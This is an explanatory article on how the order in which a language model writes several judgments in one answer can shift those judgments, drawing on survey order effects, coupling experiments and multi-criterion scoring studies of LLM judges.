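# Order effects when a language model lists several judgments in one generation

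## Why the order of writing can change a judgment

When someone asks a large language model for several judgments in one answer, the model writes them one after another. The judgments might be scores for an essay's clarity and accuracy, topic tags for a news story, or marks for twenty-five exam answers. Each judgment becomes part of the input for the next, so changing the order of the request can change the judgments. An order effect here is a change in a judgment that comes only from rearranging the items, criteria or labels.

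People show order effects too. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) cites a September 1997 poll in which Gallup asked half the respondents about Bill Clinton and then Al Gore, and the other half about Gore and then Clinton. Clinton was considered honest and trustworthy by 50% of those asked about him first and 57% of those asked about him second. For Gore, the figures were 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second. In a language model, the way it produces text explains a good part of the effect.

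### How a model comes to write a list of verdicts

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If it adds "all", the probability that the next token is "the" is 0.77. This process is called autoregressive generation, and each new token depends on the prompt and everything written so far. The system can pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities (sampling) or always take the most probable one (greedy decoding). Either way, the resulting text doesn't show whether a "yes" had a probability of 0.51 or 0.99.

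Judging is a special case of this. To classify the sentiment of a sentence, Jurafsky and Martin put it in a prompt that ends just before the answer, then compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. A model used to score, label or compare texts in this way is an LLM judge. LLM judges are popular because human annotation is expensive, and they perform well on many tasks. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten recent models and found an average accuracy of 96.5% at marking answers to hard questions right or wrong when given the correct answer. On a seven-point scale for sentiment and toxicity, the judges' average scores typically differed from the human average by 0.11 points. But these judges dealt with one item at a time, and the figures do not apply to judging a list.

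Researchers ask for a list of judgments mostly to save money. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (Pipal, Vogel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of labelling 100,000 texts on four variables. With one text and one variable per call, this takes 400,000 calls. Putting 25 texts in each prompt and asking for all four variables together takes 4,000 calls and cuts the token bill by over 80%, because each prompt includes the instructions once instead of repeating them for every judgment. There are also fewer calls to wait for, and the model returns its answer as one JSON object, a text format with named fields that a program can read directly. This is joint generation, whereas a separate query asks for one judgment and shows the model none of the others.

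Average accuracy can stay nearly the same while some verdicts go up and others go down, as Xie and Alanwar (2026) point out in *Judged in Company*. Six of the eight models that Pipal and colleagues tested lost less than two percentage points of accuracy with up to 100 tweets in a prompt, but this small loss doesn't rule out changes to individual verdicts.

### The same judgments in another order

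Write x for the prompt, including whatever the model has to judge, and y1 to yk for the k judgments in the order in which the model writes them. The chain rule of probability gives the probability of the whole list:

p(y1, …, yk | x) = p(y1 | x) × p(y2 | x, y1) × … × p(yk | x, y1, …, yk−1)

There are k! ways to order k judgments, or 720 for six judgments. With exact probabilities, every order gives the same joint probability. The joint probability is a product of conditional probabilities, each of which is a ratio. For example, p(y2 | x, y1) is the probability of the first two judgments together divided by the probability of the first alone, both given x. Each numerator cancels with the next denominator, leaving only the probability of the complete set, which doesn't depend on the order. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, prove this for any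 reordering of a token sequence.

A trained model only estimates probabilities, and its estimates can contradict one another. *CONTESTS* (2024) gives a deliberately extreme example with two words, in which one pair of estimates puts the probability that both are "yes" at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the other pair puts it at 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Real contradictions are milder but easy to find. LLaDA-2.1 can fill in the tokens of a text in any order, so the orders can be compared directly. *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that the log-probability of a fixed text changes by up to 0.49 nats per token from one order to another. This changes the probability by a factor of about 1.6 for one token and more than 130 for ten tokens at that rate. *Reviving Any-Subset Autoregressive Models with Principled Parallel Sampling and Speculative Decoding* (2025) notes that the orders would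 agree in a model of this kind after perfect training, but perfect training would require infinite data and capacity.

Luo and colleagues trained 27 small GPT-2 models on the same neuroscience papers, some on forward text, some on backward text and some on tokens in a fixed scrambled order. Forward and backward models ranked passages almost identically (correlations above 0.99), but the forward models predicted the text consistently better, and the gap widened with model size. The scrambled models produced very different results. The study shows that learned token probabilities depend on direction, but it used separate models for each order and didn't measure how much reordering a list of verdicts would change them.

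An ordinary chat model writes only from left to right, so getting the judgments in another order requires asking for them in that order, which changes the prompt x. The chain rule does not relate probabilities under two different prompts. Kang therefore gives each order its own joint distribution and notes that probability theory alone does not force the two to match. A model that perfectly imitated the respondents of the Gallup poll would reproduce their order effect. The requirement that both orders give the same answer comes from the task, because whether a news story is about public health does not depend on which tag comes first on the form.

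### Two tags, worked through

Take a judge that decides whether a news story deserves tag A, "public health", and tag B, "government policy". With A first, it gives A a probability of 0.6. If it has written A, it gives B a probability of 0.8; if it has rejected A, 0.3. Over all the answers it might write, B therefore appears with probability

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60

If the model judges B first, it must give B a probability of 0.60 to be consistent. It must then give A a probability of 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.80 after accepting B, or 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.30 after rejecting it. Suppose the model instead gives B a probability of 0.45, but still gives A 0.80 after accepting B and 0.30 after rejecting it.

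| Tags in the answer | A first | B first, consistent | B first, P(B) = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| A only | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.165 |
| B only | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| neither | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.385 |

The gap of 0.15 between 0.60 and 0.45 is an order effect as Kang measures it, which is the change in a question's overall probability of "yes" when it comes second instead of first. No adjustment to A could close the gap, because answers with both tags have a probability of 0.48 in the first column, and B cannot be less probable than A and B together. The effect is larger under greedy decoding. The model writes both tags if A comes first but neither if B does, because B then has a probability of only 0.45, and A has a probability of 0.30 once B is rejected.

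The dependence behind B's jump from 0.3 to 0.8 may be entirely correct. Stories about public health are often about government policy, so a judge unsure about both tags should raise the probability of one on learning that the other applies. This dependence appears in both of the first two columns, where there is no order effect.

(Middling probabilities make the arithmetic easy to follow, but they may flatter real models. In a pilot with the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, Kang found nearly all the probability on one answer for 17 of 18 question pairs. A model like that will tend to show an order effect as an outright reversal.)

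With the same numbers, "confidence" in B can mean two things. Conditional confidence is the probability the model gives B after the particular judgments it has already written, which is 0.8 or 0.3. Marginal confidence is the average of that probability over all the earlier judgments the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities, which is 0.60. A program that reads the probability of B from a single answer gets the conditional confidence, not the marginal one.

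Whether to choose tags by their marginal probabilities or as the most probable combination depends on how errors are counted. *On Aggregation in Ensembles of Multilabel Classifiers* (2020) explains that if each tag is scored separately, it is enough to keep every tag whose marginal passes the threshold, even when the tags are related. If only a completely correct set counts, the goal is the most probable combination, which choosing by marginals may not find.

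Greedy decoding can miss the most probable combination of tags, and it can produce an order effect even when the model's probabilities come from the same joint distribution in either order. Suppose the probabilities are 0.27 for both tags, 0.33 for A only, 0.36 for B only and 0.04 for neither. With A first, the model accepts A at 0.60 and then rejects B, whose probability given A is 0.45. With B first, it accepts B at 0.63 and then rejects A, whose probability given B is 0.43. The answer is therefore A alone in one order and B alone in the other. (Judging each tag by its marginal probability, 0.60 or 0.63, would select both.) In *Classifier Chains*, a review of methods that predict labels one after another, Read, Pfahringer and colleagues (2019) therefore attach two conditions to the claim that order is irrelevant. The probabilities must be the true ones and the search through combinations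 must be exhaustive, and an LLM judge writing JSON usually meets neither condition.

### Reading order and writing order

When a model judges twenty-five exam answers in one generation, the reading order is the order of the answers in the prompt, and the writing order is the order of the verdicts in the output. The two usually match, so each item has the same position in both lists, but they can be varied separately. For example, one can keep the prompt's list fixed and ask for the verdicts in reverse, or shuffle the items in the prompt and keep a given item's verdict first.

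Other items can influence a verdict in two ways, which Xie and Alanwar call the text channel and the verdict channel. When the model writes its verdict on the twelfth item of twenty-five, it has already processed the texts of the other twenty-four, including the thirteen that come later, and these can influence the verdict through the text channel. It has also written eleven verdicts, which can influence the twelfth through the verdict channel. Since verdicts can only influence later ones, the first verdict is subject only to the text channel.

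Reshuffling a batch changes both the earlier verdicts and the neighbouring texts, so a different result doesn't show which one caused it. Separating them requires changing one while keeping the other fixed. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) isolates the effect of an earlier verdict by comparing pairs of conversations that differ only in one token, the model's earlier "yes" or "no". Xie and Alanwar edited the earlier verdicts and the neighbouring texts separately and found that both contribute to the order effect. When a model gives several scores to one text, there are no neighbouring texts, so the remaining possible influences are the wording and order of the criteria in the prompt and the scores already written. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reports an experiment of this kind, in which one criterion was moved to different places in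 the output.

The best-known order effect in LLM judges is position bias, which concerns the order of what the judge reads. When choosing the better of two candidate answers, the judge favours one position in the prompt. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, gave four judges pairs of summaries of similar length in both orders. Swapping the order changed the preferred summary in 24% of pairs for the most consistent combination of judge and prompt layout, and in 53% for the least consistent. The favoured position was mostly the one next to the source article. DeepSeek-V3.1 leaned towards the second summary when the article came after the pair, and overwhelmingly towards the first when the article came before it.

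All of this can happen without a list of verdicts. The judge makes one choice between two texts, so no earlier choice in its answer can influence it. The standard remedy, swapping the candidates and asking again, therefore addresses the order in which the judge reads the candidates. It doesn't address whether the first nine scores a judge writes affect the tenth.

### When a verdict should ignore its neighbours

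When items are unrelated, the verdict on one should not depend on the others or on its position in the prompt. For example, a student's mark should not change because of another student's answer to a different question, or because of the order in which the two answers appear. Xie and Alanwar call a judge with this property separable. They compare separability to the assumption of no interference in causal inference, under which treating one patient does not affect another's outcome. Nothing in the design of a standard language model enforces separability, because the model generates each verdict with access to all the preceding text.

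Applied to related labels, the same standard would throw away information. Madaan, Rajagopal and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional set generation using SEQ2SEQ models*, use the example of emotion tags in data where joy always comes with pride. A model that has written "joy" can add "pride" with certainty, whereas one that starts with "pride" still has to choose between joy and love. Read and colleagues report that chains of classifiers, each receiving the earlier labels as input, often beat independent classifiers even when every label counts on its own. The price is that an early mistake travels down the chain. Order ceases to matter in theory if the labels are independent given the text, and Madaan and colleagues think that this is often untrue of language data. (Training on labels in one fixed order makes matters worse, since the reverse order then looks almost impossible to the model.)

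"Given the text" matters here because one label should inform another only to the extent that reading the text leaves doubt. *A Flexible Class of Dependence-aware Multi-Label Loss Functions* (2020) distinguishes dependence across a whole collection from dependence at a single instance. Public health and government policy may go together across a newspaper's archive, but if a story plainly describes a new vaccination law, the tag "public health" should add next to nothing to the case for "government policy".

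For related judgments, the sensible requirement is weaker than separability. The judgments may depend on each other, but their joint distribution should be the same in every order. A model can meet this requirement even if the dependence comes from copying its earlier answer. Kang analyses a simple mechanism in which a model repeats its first answer with a fixed probability and otherwise answers the second question as if it stood alone. If the repetition probability is 0.5 and each tag has a probability of 0.6 on its own, the probability of B is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 after A is accepted and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 after A is rejected. These are the numbers in the worked example, and because the two tags are equally likely on their own, reversing them doesn't change the joint distribution. The model would therefore pass the order test here. Detecting the copying would require knowing how often the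 two tags really go together in stories that leave the same doubt.

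## Two yes/no questions: how one answer moves the next

When a list has only two judgments, it is easy to change the first by hand and see what happens to the second. Armstrong did this with 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nineteen had gone through instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, and the other three were base models, which had not.

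The questions concerned 120 entities: 30 activities, 30 foods, 30 animals and 30 social groups. Every entity in a group got the same six questions. Those for chess included "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess dangerous?", and those for politicians included whether most are honest, whether most are trustworthy and whether most are overpaid. Six questions make 30 ordered pairs, or 3,600 across all the entities. In each conversation the model received one question, then a "Yes" or "No" that Armstrong had inserted as if the model had written it, then the other question. Armstrong used the system prompt, a standing instruction at the top of the conversation, to tell the model to answer in one word as "a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey".

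### Measuring the pull of the first answer

Armstrong measured the second answer in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "Yes" divided by the probability of "No". Log-odds are 0 when the two are equally likely, positive when "Yes" is more likely and negative when "No" is. The coupling of a pair of questions is the difference that the first answer makes to the second:

coupling = (log-odds after a first "Yes") − (log-odds after a first "No")

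For example, the judge in the previous section gave tag B a probability of 0.8 after accepting tag A and 0.3 after rejecting it. The log-odds are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386 and ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.847, so the coupling, which is their difference, is 2.23. A positive coupling means that a yes to the second question is more likely after a yes to the first than after a no, and a negative coupling means that it is less likely.

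A large coupling need not change any verdict. If the two probabilities are 0.999 and 0.991, the coupling is still 2.2, but the model almost always writes "Yes" in both cases. A coupling can also exist without an order effect, as with the consistent judge in the worked example, which has a coupling of 2.23 in both directions. Some coupling is also reasonable in Armstrong's survey. A respondent who calls most politicians honest will probably call them trustworthy, and one who calls a tomato a fruit may well refuse to call it a vegetable.

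On average, switching the first answer changed the probability of a second "Yes" by 0.06 to 0.22 in 21 of the 22 models. In the exception, the tiny Qwen3-0.6B, the average change was 0.71, and the second answer followed the first for every pair. Even when it got the second question on its own, this model was rarely confident, giving its preferred answer a probability below 0.90 in 1,795 of 1,800 test cases.

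In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, more than half of the pairs had a negative coupling, meaning that a second "Yes" was less likely after a "Yes" than after a "No". In five of these models, the share was about 80% or more. All three base models showed the opposite tendency. Some of the negative couplings occur because the categories exclude each other, as fruit and vegetable do. But most of the questions don't exclude each other, so a share of 80% seems too high to be explained by their meaning.

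### One direction inside the model

Armstrong then looked for the effect in the models' internal states. For each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer and uses when it processes later tokens. Armstrong ran the same conversation once with "Yes" and once with "No", then subtracted the answer token's list in one run from its list in the other. The difference, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, shows what the answer changed inside the model. Armstrong calls it the question's commitment direction. It depends only on the first question, because the second has not appeared yet.

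If the arrows of two questions point in similar directions, the coupling between the questions tends to be more positive. Armstrong checked this on held-out entities, which were not used to choose the layer to examine. The rank correlation between similarity of direction and coupling was between 0.43 and 0.85, depending on the model (1 would mean the two rankings match exactly), and was generally higher in larger models. Part of this correlation comes from questions that merely resemble each other. After correcting for the questions' wording and for the model's state just before the answer, it was 0.27 to 0.68. The correlation was also higher when the model was already sure of the second answer. It averaged 0.75 for second answers with a standalone probability of at least 0.99, but 0.53 for those below 0.90, which an earlier answer can most easily overturn.

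Averaging the arrows over many questions gives one shared direction for each model. Armstrong reran the conversations while holding the states' component along this direction at its usual value, in the layers where later tokens pick up the first answer. In the instruction-tuned models, this left at most 15% of the coupling, or at most 17% when Armstrong split the answers by confidence. Doing the same with a random direction left at least 75%. So a "Yes" about chess and a "Yes" about politicians change the model's internal state in much the same way, and the next answer depends on that change.

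Removing the shared direction has drawbacks as a remedy. The direction also carries part of a model's general tendency to say yes or no. Even a version of the method that Armstrong adapted to do less damage reversed 34% of the answers to single questions in Qwen3-4B and 40% in Qwen3-1.7B. Armstrong advises against using the method without testing it on the task at hand. It also requires access to the model's internal states, which API users of closed models do not have.

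The same trace can move the next answer towards "Yes" or towards "No". Armstrong moved the internal state a fixed distance along the shared direction, from "No" towards "Yes", and measured the change in the second answer. In two base models, the second answer always moved towards "Yes" on average. In the third, it moved towards "No" for 21% of questions. In the instruction-tuned versions of these three models, it moved towards "No" for between 14% and 49% of questions. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later release built on one of the same base models, the share was 96%.

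In that last model, a different system prompt reversed the effect. When the model answered as a survey respondent, 12% of pairs had a positive coupling, compared with 81% when the prompt described it as a helpful assistant. The other five models that Armstrong tested this way changed by at most 18 percentage points. Still, anyone who rewrites a judge's system prompt after checking for order effects should check again.

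### The Clinton and Gore poll

To find an order effect, one has to ask the questions in both orders. Kang did this with a test from research on people.

The Gallup poll mentioned earlier had 1,002 respondents. Gore's lead was 18 points when one compares the ratings each man got in first place, and 3 points when one compares those in second place. Survey researchers call this narrowing a consistency effect. *Quantum cognition beyond Hilbert space II* (2016) gives the full breakdown, leaving out people who did not answer yes or no:

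| Considered honest | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.4899 | 0.5625 |
| Clinton only | 0.0447 | 0.0255 |
| Gore only | 0.1767 | 0.1991 |
| Neither | 0.2887 | 0.2129 |

With Gore first, "both" was more common and "neither" less common. But the share of people who gave the two men different answers was almost the same: 0.0447 + 0.1767 = 0.221 with Clinton first, and 0.0255 + 0.1991 = 0.225 with Gore first. This is the QQ ("quantum question") equality, which holds when the probability that the two answers differ is the same in both orders, even if the probability of each "yes" changes. According to Kang, earlier research found that it holds closely across 72 datasets, most of them national surveys.

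The name comes from Wang and Busemeyer's *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (2013), which derives the equality from the mathematics of quantum measurement. They represent a person's belief as an arrow, and each question as a set of axes, one for "yes" and one for "no". Answering turns the arrow onto the axis of the chosen answer, and the next question starts from there. In their illustration, the probability of "yes" is 0.70 for Clinton and 0.96 for Gore when each comes first. The two sets of axes are 45 degrees apart, so the probability of "yes" is 0.50 for whichever man comes second. The two answers differ with a probability of 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50 when Clinton comes first and 0.48 + 0.02 = 0.50 when Gore does.

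The copying judge from the previous section, which repeats its first answer half the time, satisfies the same equality by much simpler means. It showed no order effect there only because the two tags were equally likely on their own. Now let A have a probability of 0.6 and B 0.8. In second place, B falls to 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.70, and A rises to 0.70 by the same sum. That is a clear order effect, and a consistency effect like the one in the poll. The answers can disagree only when the judge does not repeat itself, so the probability of disagreement is

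0.5 × (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.22

The expression in brackets is the probability that two independent answers differ, and it doesn't depend on which question comes first. Kang proves that this holds for any repetition rate and any pair of starting probabilities. Passing the QQ test is therefore no evidence of whether a judge has copied its earlier answer, and it doesn't rule out an order effect.

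(As an account of people, plain repetition is too simple. It predicts larger order effects when the two starting probabilities are further apart, and Kang notes a correlation of only 0.04 in the human data. *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* uses a wider class of repeat-choice models to explain the equality without quantum probability.)

Uneven repetition does fail the test. If the judge repeats a "yes" 70% of the time but a "no" only 30%, the probability that its two answers differ in the same example is 0.26 with A first and 0.18 with B first. A failure could show that a judge repeats "yes" more often than "no", but only if its probabilities are spread out enough for the difference to show.

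### When nearly every probability is close to 0 or 1

Kang's pilot used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model whose coupling changed sign in Armstrong's experiment. The pilot had 18 pairs of questions: ten from published surveys, three from surveys but with the names changed (Tony Blair and Gordon Brown for Clinton and Gore), and five new ones. Kang recorded the probability of each answer to the first question, then continued the conversation once with each answer and recorded the probabilities for the second question. Multiplying these by the probability of the first answer used gives the probability of each of the four combinations. Kang then repeated this with the questions in reverse order.

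The difficulty was that, with a plain instruction to judge, the model was nearly certain of its answers for 17 of the 18 pairs. Kang calls a pair saturated when one answer has a probability above 0.99 at more than half of the points measured. For the eight pairs whose original survey year was known, Kang also told the model to answer as an average American adult would have in that year, and seven of these pairs were saturated. Armstrong's data suggest that such certainty is common. Across the 19 instruction-tuned models, 67% of the second questions, when asked alone, got an answer with a probability of at least 0.99, and for Kang's model the figure was 88%. However, the two smallest models had no answers that certain.

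Order still mattered, often a great deal. Thirteen of the 18 pairs failed the QQ test and five passed, but a pair can pass even when order has a large effect. In one passing pair, when question A came first, the model said yes to both questions with a probability of 0.387 and no to both with a probability of 0.613. When B came first, it said no to both with a probability of essentially 1. The pair passed perfectly because the two answers always matched in both orders, yet the probability of a "yes" to each question was 39 percentage points lower when B came first.

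Even the 0.387 is misleading, because it is the average of two very different results. In 13 of the pairs the model had to answer with the letter A or B, and Kang ran each of these pairs twice, swapping the letters the second time to test their effect. In this pair, the probability of two yeses was about 0.68 with one assignment and 0.09 with the other. For the Clinton and Gore pair, putting Clinton first made disagreement 56 points less likely under one assignment and 92 points more likely under the other. Swapping the letters changed the test result for four of the 13 pairs.

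In Kang's pilot, a probability of 0.999 mostly meant that the model would give the same answer nearly every time to that exact prompt. The model could still give the opposite answer if the questions came in another order or the letters changed places. Running the same prompt a hundred times would not reveal this, because all hundred answers would agree. Unlike a poll percentage, the probability doesn't measure the share of people who would say yes, and it doesn't measure the chance that the verdict is right. Kang recommends checking for saturation and swapping the labels before interpreting such probabilities. The same problem affects programs that rank tags by their probabilities.

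More varied answers would not solve the problem by themselves. Kang points out that repeated samples from one model measure variation in that model's output, not the differences between people that a poll measures. Combining several personas or models comes closer to a population, but the result depends on how the researcher chooses and weights them. Opposite order effects can also cancel in the total, so Kang recommends reporting each persona or model separately.

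### From two turns to one list

A list of verdicts written in one answer differs from these conversations in several ways. One is that Armstrong chose the first answer, and for about two thirds of the questions, one of the two inserted answers had a probability of 1% or less under the model. A model may react differently to an unlikely answer than to one it would normally write. This is less of a problem for Kang's calculation, which gives little weight to unlikely first answers.

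Both experiments also put the questions in separate turns, so the model had to answer the first before the second appeared. In joint generation, the prompt usually contains all the questions from the start. In a conversation, a new question also comes between the two answers, while in a JSON list there may be only a comma and a field name. It isn't obvious which format makes the first answer affect the second more.

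Finally, the models answered immediately, with a single word or letter. Armstrong and Kang both ran their Qwen3 models without letting them write out reasoning before answering. A model that reasons first could settle all its verdicts before writing any down, and the order in which it considers the questions might then matter more than their order on the form. The models also gave no scores, and none were among the strongest now available.

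A single earlier answer can change a later one in other formats too, as Xie and Alanwar found when they edited verdicts inside a batch. But the size and direction of the effect may not stay the same. If a new system prompt can reverse the direction in the same model, a new answer format might as well.

Questionnaire results show how much this varies between models. In *CAPE* (2025), models answered personality questions with the earlier exchanges still in context. The questions came in random order, grouped by trait, or rotating through the traits. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo gave stable personality profiles, but Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B gave profiles that changed considerably, especially when questions were grouped by trait. All four models are now old.

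Human results also don't show what to expect from a model. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) describes an experiment on affordable housing that randomised whether the "near" or the "far" question came first. The order changed the estimated effect of proximity in all four open-weight models tested, by between 0.10 and 0.37 on the study's scale. Among people, the estimated change was 0.04, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The study did not test whether the models and the people differed.

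The closest case to a list of verdicts is *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), in which a model played 1,141 invented people and answered 36 survey questions for each in a single call. Between runs with the questions in the same order, up to 14% of the personas changed an answer. When each persona got the questions in its own random order, up to 32% did. The average error compared with the real survey still fell slightly, from 16.8 to 14.8 percentage points, and the model overestimated and underestimated the same things. Shuffling changed both the order in which the model read the questions and the order in which it wrote the answers, so either could have caused the extra changes.

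## Several criteria scored for one text

When a model scores one text on several criteria, the order of the criteria and the scores already written can affect each new score. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara measured this in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), using SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries of 100 news articles. Experts had rated each summary for coherence (how well the sentences work together), consistency (whether the facts match the article), fluency (the quality of individual sentences) and relevance (the choice of content). GPT-4 scored all four criteria in that order in one answer, each on a scale from 1 to 10.

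GPT-4's scores for coherence and consistency had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the experts' scores. GPT-4's second score could be predicted almost exactly from its first, even though a well-organised summary can easily get its facts wrong. The experts' figure may be low partly because they gave most summaries a 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, and scores that barely vary tend to correlate weakly with other scores. Stureborg and colleagues accept that some dependence between the scores is valid, but think this much is harmful. They call it anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen.

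### Two judges with a similar correlation

Another explanation, which doesn't involve order, is that the judge might form an overall impression of the summary before writing anything, and this impression might influence all four scores. In people, this is called the halo effect. The term comes from the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who in 1920 described raters whose general feeling about a person affected their ratings of separate qualities.

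Suppose a summary deserves 4 for coherence and 2 for consistency. An "impression judge" forms an overall impression of 3, then scores each criterion halfway between that impression and the deserved score. An "anchored judge" scores the first criterion correctly, then scores the second halfway between its deserved score and the first score.

| | Coherence first | Consistency first |
|---|---|---|
| Impression judge | coherence 3.5, consistency 2.5 | coherence 3.5, consistency 2.5 |
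| Anchored judge | coherence 4, consistency 3 | coherence 3, consistency 2 |

Both judges' scores make the criteria look more closely related than they are. Even if coherence and consistency were unrelated across many summaries and varied equally, the impression judge's scores for them would correlate at 0.60 and the anchored judge's at 0.71. A high correlation therefore doesn't prove an order effect. Reordering the criteria is a better test because it changes the anchored judge's scores but not the impression judge's.

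Stureborg and colleagues also ran this test, but with GPT-3.5-Turbo instead of GPT-4. They tried coherence in each position from first to fourth and used Kendall's tau to measure how well its scores agreed with the experts'. Kendall's tau is the share of summary pairs that the judge and the experts rank the same way, minus the share they rank in opposite ways. It was 0.400 with coherence first, 0.391 with it second, 0.359 third and 0.368 fourth.

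An anchored judge would produce a decline like this, because its later scores partly reflect other criteria. But the decline is small. If ties are ignored, the judge and the experts agree on 70% of pairs at a tau of 0.400 and on 68% at 0.359. The figures come from one old model and have no margins of error, so they are weak evidence on their own.

### Rotating the criteria

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested every criterion in every position with six open-weight judges. The judges scored 96 human-written stories from the HANNA collection on six criteria, including empathy and surprise, and 400 summaries from SummEval on the usual four criteria. They gave each criterion a whole number from 1 to 5 and wrote no explanations.

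Four criteria can be listed in 24 orders, and Xu and colleagues used eight of them. If the original list is ABCD, the eight are its rotations (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC) and the rotations of the reversed list (DCBA, CBAD, BADC, ADCB). Each criterion appears exactly twice in each position. With six criteria, the same method gives twelve orders.

Xu and colleagues ran a Friedman test for each judge and criterion. The test ranks the scores each text received with the criterion in different positions, then checks whether some positions rank higher more often than chance would explain. Of the 60 tests, 58 were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about three. The table shows the difference between a criterion's average scores in its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions.

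| Judge | HANNA, average gap | HANNA, largest gap | SummEval, average gap | SummEval, largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.61 |

A gap of 0.80 between the best and worst positions is large on a five-point scale, though two positions picked at random would usually differ by less. Larger models were not reliably steadier than smaller ones in the same family. The pattern also varied from judge to judge, so no single correction (such as adding a fraction of a point to later scores) would work for all of them. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, scored the stories' engagement 0.77 points higher when that criterion came first than when it came fourth.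 Averaging over the rotations removes the imbalance between positions, but it clearly improved agreement with human raters in only six of the twelve combinations of judge and dataset.

These are shifts in averages, and anchoring can change individual scores without changing an average. The anchored judge above lowers the coherence score when consistency deserves a lower score than coherence, and raises it when consistency deserves a higher one. If both criteria deserve the same score on average, these changes cancel out, and a test that compares averages may find no effect, even though Kendall's tau would fall. If one criterion usually deserves a higher score than the other, its average will drop when it is scored second.

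The rotations also leave some orders out. In all eight orders above, A comes first or straight after B or D, never straight after C. If the score for C had an especially strong effect on the score for A, that effect would be hard to detect with this design.

### Reading the criteria or writing the scores

Xu and colleagues' prompt lists the criteria under the instruction "evaluate in this order", and the judge writes its scores in the same order. Moving engagement from first to fourth therefore changes its position in the prompt and puts three scores before it in the answer. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes.

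The rotations offer a partial way to find out. Each criterion comes first in two of them, so the judge scores it before writing any other scores. If its score differs between those two orders, the cause must be the order in which the judge read the other criteria. Xu and colleagues report only an average for each position, which combines the two orders.

Do, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Autoregressive Score Generation for Multi-trait Essay Scoring*, trained T5, a much smaller language model, to read a school essay and write up to eleven scores, from "voice" to an overall mark. The input contains the essay and the assignment number, but no list of criteria. This allows a cleaner comparison, because the model learns the order of the scores in training, and reversing it changes only the order in which the model writes them.

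Do and colleagues put the specialised criteria first and the overall mark last, reasoning that a general score often depends on the specific ones. Agreement with human graders averaged 0.695 in this order and 0.686 in reverse, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was slightly lower in reverse for all eleven criteria, but the average difference of 0.009 is smaller than the standard deviation between test runs, which was about 0.02. Eleven separate models, one per criterion, averaged 0.683, so having the earlier scores in context did not reduce agreement and may have increased it.

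This result doesn't carry over directly to a general-purpose judge. Do and colleagues trained a new model for each order, whereas rearranging a prompt leaves the model unchanged. They also measured agreement with graders, which can stay the same while individual scores change. Later research on specialised essay scorers hasn't settled the matter. *Trait-Aware Policy Optimization for Autoregressive Multi-Trait Essay Scoring* (2026) still fixes one order in advance and treats an answer in any other order as invalid.

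Xu and colleagues also tested a separate effect, the order of the score options. The judge scored only one criterion, so no earlier score could influence its choice, and the prompt described what each score from 1 to 5 means. Xu and colleagues shuffled these descriptions so that each appeared equally often in each position. A judge with no preference for a position would choose each position 20% of the time. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the last description 31% of the time and the first 12% of the time, while GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first.

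A judge can show one of these effects without much of the other. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no preference among the positions of the score options, yet the order of the criteria shifted its average scores by 0.25 to 0.30 points. The paper also reports that reordering the score options changed the top-ranked answer for 15% to 41% of prompts, but this figure doesn't measure the effect of criterion order.

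### Commercial models

All six of these judges are open-weight models. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tested about a dozen models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Padolsey, *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*). The average clarity score was about 3.5% lower when clarity came last than when it came earlier, or 0.14 points for a text that would otherwise get a 4. Larger shifts in opposite directions may partly cancel out in this figure, because it combines several models and Xu and colleagues found that the effect differs between models.

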